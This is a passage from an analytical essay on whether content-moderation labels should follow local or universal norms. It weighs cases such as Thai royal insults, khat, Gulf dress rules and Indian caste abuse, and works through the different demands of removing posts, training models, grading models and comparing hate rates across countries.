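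Gabriel doubts that the consensus covers much yet. Nearly everyone accepts that people deserve some protection from physical violence, but there is less support for rights to particular goods and services. People who all endorse "fairness", for example, may disagree about what it requires. He also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics in which Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented, so the documents' apparent agreement may leave out much of the world. A labeller limited to the consensus would have little guidance on short sleeves, khat or the king, and the company would still have to decide whose judgment to follow.

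### Who speaks for a country

National laws are public and fairly easy to find, and a company may have to obey them anyway. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian forum with three million users, follows each country's laws and culture and assigns moderators to posts from their own countries. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are satisfied, but doubt that a much larger platform could copy this approach. The same policy would remove the parasite post in Thailand. A law is least convincing as evidence of a country's norms when the government has used it to protect itself from the people it claims to represent.

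A majority has a better claim to speak for everyone, but not always on every subject. Suppose a representative survey of adults in a Gulf country found 60 percent in favour of the short-sleeves rule, which restricts women but not men. If half of those surveyed were men, and 80 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women supported the rule, the national figure would hide the fact that most of the women opposed it.

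A localized labeller usually learns from annotators' judgments, but an annotator's nationality can be a poor guide to whose norms those judgments reflect. Most moderators of Swahili posts in CDT's study were Kenyan, because contractors preferred to hire where they had offices. Some of TikTok's moderators couldn't remember which interpretation applied to which region. According to research that Shahid and colleagues cite, during the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced how ethnic hate speech was labelled, while minority moderators had little influence over policy. A dataset from that team would have contained local norms, but many of its labels would have come from one side of the conflict.

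Shahid and colleagues propose that governments require platforms to recruit local moderators, and point to Indian rules that require large platforms to appoint staff in the country. Local staff would understand more of the posts, but the government could threaten them more easily. This is a serious drawback where users already suspect that posts are removed for political reasons.

Newspapers are another possible source of local norms. Chan and colleagues trained a separate model on news from each of ten places, treating local media as a partial record of local culture. In the four countries with enough data for a test, all these models detected violations better than a model without the news training. But Indian news also improved detection on British content, so some of the gain probably came from additional or more recent text. Where a government controls the press, a model trained on newspapers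 will learn mainly what the government wants people to read.

The people a post harms often know things that other local annotators don't. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues about a labelling team that included activists, gender scholars and survivors of harassment. The team knew that "shuttlecock" was an insult for Muslim women who wear a burqa. They also recognised comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of the harassment that Indian women face online. The researcher expected gig workers, who are usually men, to rate such comments harmless. Both groups could be Indian, so a model trained on either group's labels could be described as applying Indian norms.

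Even those harmed disagree with one another, and the experts who speak on their behalf may not share their social position. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that several of their Indian interviewees probably came from upper castes. Royalists can also sincerely say that the parasite post harms them.

One response is to let each person choose. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish guidance that users consent to from goals that experts impose on them, and argue that one can reject paternalism without accepting naive relativism. Individual choice works well for an assistant that helps one person with their own plans. But a moderation label also affects the post's author, its other readers and its target, and one user can't consent for them.

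### Which harms may vary

If neither the country nor the company can decide alone, some principle has to determine which judgments of harm may vary by country. Three proposals seem promising.

- Injury or offence: countries may set their own rules about posts that upset or disgust people, but not about posts that damage someone's safety, livelihood or ability to take part in public life.
- Who bears the cost: a local norm has a stronger claim when the people who support it also bear its costs, and a weaker one when the costs fall on others.
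- Whether dissent is possible: a local norm has a stronger claim when people bound by it can argue against it openly, including on the platform.

All three considerations count against letting Article 112 determine the label of the parasite post. The post offends royalists but doesn't threaten the king's safety or his place in public life. Removing it would harm the king's critics, and the law makes it dangerous for them to say what they think of him.

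| Local label | Injury or offence? | Who bears the cost of the label? | Can people object to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste abuse is "acceptable" | Injury | People from oppressed castes | Yes, but at the risk of more abuse |
| A khat video is "drug promotion" | Possible injury, mostly to users | Tanzanians who sell, use or film khat | Only if the rule allows debate |
| Short sleeves are "indecent" | Offence | Women | Hardly, if the video is the objection |
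| "You are my sweetheart" is "harassment" | Offence once, injury if repeated | People who send it to strangers | Yes |

Caste abuse is the clearest case for a label that doesn't vary by region. People from oppressed castes told Elswah and colleagues that they faced more targeted harassment and that platforms didn't respond to their reports. Labeling the abuse acceptable would make them suffer for other people's prejudice. Local people would still have to identify the slurs, but a regional majority that finds the words normal shouldn't be able to change the label.

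Khat is the best candidate for a label that varies by country. People can reasonably disagree about whether the pleasure of a stimulant is worth its risks, and a stricter rule in Tanzania doesn't single out a despised group. The problem is that TikTok's rule is so broad. Elswah and colleagues report that moderators had to remove Tanzanian videos that featured khat, which would presumably include a video of a farmer chewing it while arguing that it should be legal. A rule against advertising khat would still let Tanzanians argue about it.

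The short-sleeves rule is the hard case for people who want to respect local norms. Many people in the Gulf, including many women, may sincerely believe in modest dress, and the coloniality critique applies to a foreign company that overrules them. Yet the rule fails all three tests. Its defenders can reasonably reply that other platforms restrict nudity. Those limits also rest partly on convention and can restrict women more than men, so they may fail the same tests. The remaining difference is one of degree, because a woman who can't show her forearms loses far more of ordinary life online than one who can't appear naked.

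A platform could reduce the conflict by labelling what the video contains, such as "bare arms", and letting viewers hide such videos from their own feeds. Avoiding these videos would then be mostly up to the viewers who object. This wouldn't satisfy someone who believes the video corrupts other viewers, but it avoids labelling a woman's forearms as sexual content.

The sweetheart comment is a problem for people who want one standard. It contains no threat, insult or sexual term, so a standard limited to harms that people condemn everywhere would allow it. A global rule strict enough to catch the phrase would also remove many messages between couples. But a woman who gets such comments from strangers every day may stop posting, which is an injury. A local rule against sending them to strangers would restrict the senders only slightly, and they could still argue publicly that the comments are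 harmless. India may therefore use a stricter label than the global minimum under all three tests.

Supporters of one standard can answer that the rule against persistent unwanted attention is the same everywhere and only its application is local. That is a fair description, but in giving it they concede most of what the local side wants, because people who know how harassment works in India would decide which comments count. Survivors would decide differently from the gig workers. The labeller would also need to know who sent the comment to whom, because they can't tell from the words alone whether the sender is a stranger or a husband.

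All of these tests involve cultural assumptions. The distinction between injury and offence is easy to draw for someone who thinks of harm as damage to bodies, incomes and careers, but a believer may think that blasphemy does real damage to a community. In the 21-country study by Davani and colleagues, people who cared more about purity rated comments as slightly more offensive. The widely shared protection from violence that Gabriel describes doesn't settle whether humiliation is an injury. The cost test can identify who bears a burden, but not how large a burden is acceptable. Open debate doesn't reliably protect a small minority, since a majority can hear every argument against caste abuse and still tolerate it.

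When the tests conflict, the possibility of dissent probably deserves the most weight after protection from serious injury, because dissent helps people correct the other mistakes. A badly written rule about khat, for example, may improve if Tanzanians can complain about it. But if a rule removes its critics' posts, it will look more popular than it is, and a labeller trained on the remaining posts will underestimate how many people object.

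Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which Gabriel applies to AI, also supports this. Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a royalist or a student facing prison would have to weigh the pain of reading an insult against the danger of being unable to object to anything the government did. Most people would probably accept the insult, though someone who considered the monarchy sacred might deny that anyone can sensibly set that belief aside when choosing.

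A company can adopt part of this without settling the philosophical question. Elswah and colleagues recommend that platforms give users a way to challenge local norms that violate free expression or other human rights. A labeller could exempt posts that argue against a local rule from that rule. The exemption would protect the farmer's case for legal khat and a Tamil essay criticising Periyar. It would protect the woman in short sleeves only if the labeller recognised her video as an argument. She may not speak in it, so the company would do better to drop the rule her video breaks.

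## What each use of the labels demands

Exempting posts that argue against a local rule makes sense when a label decides whether a post stays up. But a researcher counting how often people in the Gulf post pictures of short sleeves would want posts that argue against the rule labelled like any others. Companies may use the same labels for moderation and research, and also to train and test models, although an error that hardly matters in one use can ruin another.

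### Removing posts

When labels are used to remove hateful posts, a wrong removal harms the author and a missed post harms the people it attacks. Hateful posts are so rare that wrong removals can easily outnumber correct ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that 0.29 percent of tweets on one day in 2022 were hateful under Twitter's own policy. At that rate, a labeller that caught 90 percent of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would remove 261 hateful tweets and 997 others from every 100,000, so about four in five removals would be mistakes.

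None of the labellers tested in that study found most of the hate without also flagging a lot of other text. GPT-5.1 had the same problem. Many false alarms were rude tweets that attacked no protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but even the trained annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful.

When a platform removes a post, the author needs a reason they can contest, which favours a written rule applied with help from people who understand the post. Local rules also work better for removal than for the other uses, because a platform can hide a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere.

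### Training other models

A guard model learns directly from the labels. A reward model learns to score a chatbot's replies, and further training then pushes the chatbot towards replies that score well. Random mistakes in the labels mostly cancel out in training, but a consistent tilt doesn't. Suppose a labeller's score for a post is

*p* + *b* + *e*,

where *p* is the share of Thais who would object to the post, *b* is the labeller's tilt on posts of that kind and *e* is random error that averages zero. A model trained on enough of these scores learns to predict *p* + *b*. More data makes it a more exact copy of the tilted labeller.

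Training a chatbot with a reward model can also enlarge the tilt, so that a narrow majority among raters becomes a large majority of the chatbot's answers. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer a chatbot's refusal to discuss the Thai king to a balanced answer. A standard reward model turns that preference into a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If training fully succeeds, the usual method multiplies the chatbot's odds of refusing by *e*^(0.2/*β*), where *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *β* sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. With *β* at 0.1, a chatbot that used to refuse half the time would refuse about 88 percent of the time.

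This error affects users who never see the labels and so can't contest them. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, note that developers train on raters' preferences as if everyone shared them. A pluralistic design that stores each country's answers separately therefore suits training better, since a developer can pool them later. Local labels are enough for a guard model that will serve only one country.

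### Scoring other models

When a model grades other models, its errors matter most when they are uneven. A grader that misses one unsafe answer in ten, whatever the model or language, still ranks the models correctly. If it misses more in one language, the models look safer in that language than they are, which leaves its speakers at risk. In the Japanese part of the joint test by Vij and colleagues, the failure rate was 13.9 percent based on the human reviewers' verdicts, but would have been 6.5 percent based on the grader's.

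Shared test items can reveal some of this unevenness. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares 61 model configurations on 315 prompts in ten languages. The team uses a statistical model to look for anchor prompts, which are equally difficult in every language after adjusting for overall differences between languages. It then uses these anchors to put all the scores on one scale. The method risks being circular because the team has to pick the anchors before it has a common scale. The team tested the method on simulated data where it knew the true anchors, but it describes the most realistic of these tests as a check of self-consistency, not independent validation.

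A grader should also not have the same norms as the models it grades. If a company trains a chatbot on one labeller's output and then scores the chatbot with the same labeller, any shared bias will look like good behaviour. A fixed written rule and human checks in every language suit most comparisons between models, but a claim that Thais find a model acceptable requires labels from Thais.

### Counting hate in two countries

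Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hate speech is more common in country A or country B, and each country has its own labeller. The table gives invented figures for the share of posts that each labeller flags.

| | A's posts | B's posts |
|---|---|---|
| A's labeller | 12% | 8% |
| B's labeller | 18% | 12% |

If each labeller covers only its own country, the researcher reports 12 percent for both and concludes that they have equally serious problems. Yet both labellers flag A's posts 1.5 times as often as B's. B's labeller is also stricter, flagging 1.5 times as many of any country's posts as A's does. The two differences cancel out exactly:

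12/12 = (12/8) × (8/12)

The first fraction on the right compares the two countries' posts, using A's labeller for both. The second compares the two countries' labellers, applying both to B's posts.

People in A who face more abuse would lose out if a charity or regulator divided its money by the local figures. The local figures do correctly measure how often people in each country come across posts that break their own country's standard, and a report that gives them should say that this is what they measure.

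The table is an example of cross-labelling, running every country's labeller on every country's posts. When all the labellers rank the countries in the same order, the ranking doesn't depend on whose norms the researcher chose. But if A's labeller mainly objects to insults to religion and B's to insults to ethnic groups, each might find more hate in a different country. The researcher should then publish both results and compare the countries topic by topic.

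Cross-labelling also requires each labeller to understand the other country's posts. B's labeller might flag 18 percent of A's posts partly because it misreads A's slang. Using one model for both countries doesn't solve this. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) studied politicians in 26 countries, using GPT-4.1 for the labelling and Google's Perspective as a check. Perspective scores toxic text too low in less widely supported languages. Weaker democracies use those languages more often, so its scores hid a difference between countries that appeared in GPT-4.1's labels.

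Even within one country, the amount of hate a researcher finds can depend mostly on the model. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, tested eight open models on 211 difficult comments from Singapore. The published error rates imply that Google's Gemma 2 flagged more than five times as many as Mistral Small. Ferrara concludes that the absolute amount of hate isn't well defined when models do the labelling. Ferrara instead compares which groups are attacked in English, Chinese and Malay comments, and repeats each finding with a second model. These comparisons are more reliable, but language problems can still affect them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the main model's agreement with a human on a separate sample of 89 comments was 1.00 in English and 0.65 in Malay.

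### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a similar problem when people in different countries use the same answer scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) describes a survey that asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election.

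The survey also used anchoring vignettes, which described five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water, and asked everyone to rate how much say each one had in government. One was petitioning the political parties. Another, Moses, couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared and suffered in silence. Since Moses's situation is the same whoever rates him, differences in how people rate him show differences in how they use the scale. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's own ratings of the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

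A labelling project could use test posts as its vignettes. Suppose the first post jokes about a group's food, the second calls its members thieves and the third calls for people to burn their houses. Annotators in A score them 2, 4 and 8 out of 10, and annotators in B score them 4, 7 and 9. A new post that gets a 5 in A falls between the second and third test posts, but one that gets a 5 in B falls between the first and second, so the post in A is more severe. Having 100 people in each of fifty countries rate twenty test posts would cost $30,000 at the earlier guess of one judgment a minute and $18 an hour. A later paper, *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, offers methods for choosing better vignettes and reducing the cost.

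The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the real items, and that everyone perceives the same level of severity in a vignette, apart from random error. The parasite post may violate the second assumption, because Thais and Belgians could disagree about how bad it is as well as about how bad a post must be to count as unacceptable. Calls to burn houses are safer anchors, but they are of little use for measuring how strict a country is on insults to kings.

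Strictness seems to vary by type of harm. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares labels for versions of the same 200 items in English and 37 other locales (combinations of language and country). Three annotators rated the items in each locale. The toxicity labels exactly matched the English ones only 45.7 percent of the time and were, on average, about a quarter of a step lower on a five-step scale. But labels for insults and microaggressions were slightly higher than the English ones. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own anchors, because a researcher who used toxicity ratings to correct for general strictness would adjust the insult labels in the wrong direction.

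### Correcting a model with a few human labels

Mehrotra and colleagues address another part of the measurement problem, which is estimating how a group would rate a large set of texts without asking its members to read them all. The model rates everything, and people from the group rate a small random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

model's average on all texts + average of (human label − model label) on the sample.

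Suppose a model flags 18 percent of 10,000 posts. In a random sample of 200 of those posts, it flags 40 and Thai annotators flag 30. The model's rate is 5 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the posts is 13 percent. This correction doesn't require an accurate model, but the better the model tracks human judgment, the more precise the estimate will be.

Mehrotra and colleagues add a step that collects more human labels from the groups the labelling model is predicted to get most wrong. A second model makes this prediction after an initial random sample. The estimate then weights each human label to account for the uneven sampling. The team tested this on 1,000 human ratings of how offensive comments were, and each method could use only 200 of them. A 95 percent confidence interval, the range reported around an estimate, should contain the true value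 about 95 times in 100. The table averages the results for three age groups, except in the last column.

| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Average error (points) | Error for people aged 50 or over (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 11.7% | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with a persona | 13.3% | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with rated examples | 53.3% | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Corrected, random sampling | 95.0% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
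| Corrected, targeted sampling | 95.0% | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the human correction. Targeted sampling helped the oldest group slightly but increased the average error. Mehrotra and colleagues say the method is meant for groups that models represent badly, not as a general improvement.

For countries, simple random sampling may be the better choice. The team also examined irony labels from people of five nationalities (American, Australian, British, Indian and Irish) and found no significant difference in the model's error rate between groups. Targeting has no advantage when error rates don't differ. This was one task in English, so a project should check its own initial sample before deciding.

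The correction doesn't make two countries comparable by itself. In the example of A and B, it would give an accurate 12 percent for each country under its own standard, but the researcher would still miss the difference between their posts. To fill in the other two cells of the table, people in A have to label some of B's posts, and people in B have to label some of A's. With 200 labels per cell, two countries need 800 labels. A table for fifty countries has 2,500 cells and would need 500,000 labels, which would cost about $150,000 at the same rate, not including translation. A researcher could save most of that by choosing three or four countries' standards and applying each of them to all fifty.

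### Mixed designs

No single label suits all four uses, but a company can serve them all by keeping one record for each post. For the parasite post, the record might contain a verdict of "no violation" under the common rule, estimates that 80 percent of Thais and 10 percent of Belgians would object, and a note of any legal order to block the post in Thailand. Moderators would act on the verdict and the order, developers could train on the estimates, and researchers could apply the same standards to every country's posts. Researchers should also count posts before moderators remove any, because otherwise the country with the most thorough removal will appear to have the least hate.

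In this design, the common rule covers harms that should be handled the same way in every country. Local rules can only add restrictions, so Tanzania could ban advertisements for khat but no region could permit caste abuse. People review posts when the estimates are divided or the model's confidence is low.

Review is the main running cost. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* suggests that models are good enough to choose which tweets people review, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2 percent that models scored highest. The study simulated a system in which moderators work down a list of tweets ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this system would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate. For English, preventing 80 percent would cost about 1.3 percent of the company's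 annual revenue. It would cost $21 million a year for German and 7.9 percent of revenue for all eight languages studied. These estimates assume moderators earn $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power.

The team deliberately assumed a slow review process, so the real costs could be lower, but they would differ greatly between languages. About 1,000 moderators achieved a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. A company that spent money only where it risked a fine would protect Arabic speakers much less under the same rule. The estimates also cover enforcing only one policy. Each local rule would require more reviewer training and another set of test posts, on top of the cost of building any regional model.

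People who have done this work doubt that companies would keep it up. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on 2022 workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies, universities and nonprofits. A Twitter researcher said that intimate imagery means something different in Saudi Arabia than in Finland, and that moderation runs into trouble "because we can't have country- or culture-specific policies". TikTok's regional rules show that such policies are possible, so the obstacle is probably the effort of running them at scale. Moderators already have to memorise complex, frequently changing rules and apply them in seconds.

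Companies also undervalue the constant upkeep this design needs. A former Facebook product manager told Blackwell that performance reviews there favoured new features over the slow work of dealing with outsourced moderation sites. A team that keeps a Tanzanian rule up to date would have no new feature to show in such a review. Others described platforms that moderate only what nearly everyone condemns, such as racial epithets, and neglect the rest. A company that built the common core first and never funded the local rules could end up doing the same.

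Susan Benesch, director of the nonprofit Dangerous Speech Project, suggested something close to a mixed design, in which moderators apply universal definitions differently in each culture. She called the balance "extremely tough" because some users have terrible ideas and the definitions would come from educated elites in a few countries.

The participants were mostly Western, and the workshops took place before language models that accept a written policy were widely available. Those models make a local rule much easier to change, but people still have to notice when it needs changing and decide the cases where the model's confidence is low.

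Local reviewers can also become unavailable. One participant recalled a hurricane that cut power across the Philippines, so no reviewers there could work. A company that refers contested posts to local reviewers needs a second team elsewhere that reads the same languages, and a rule for whether posts stay up while they await review.
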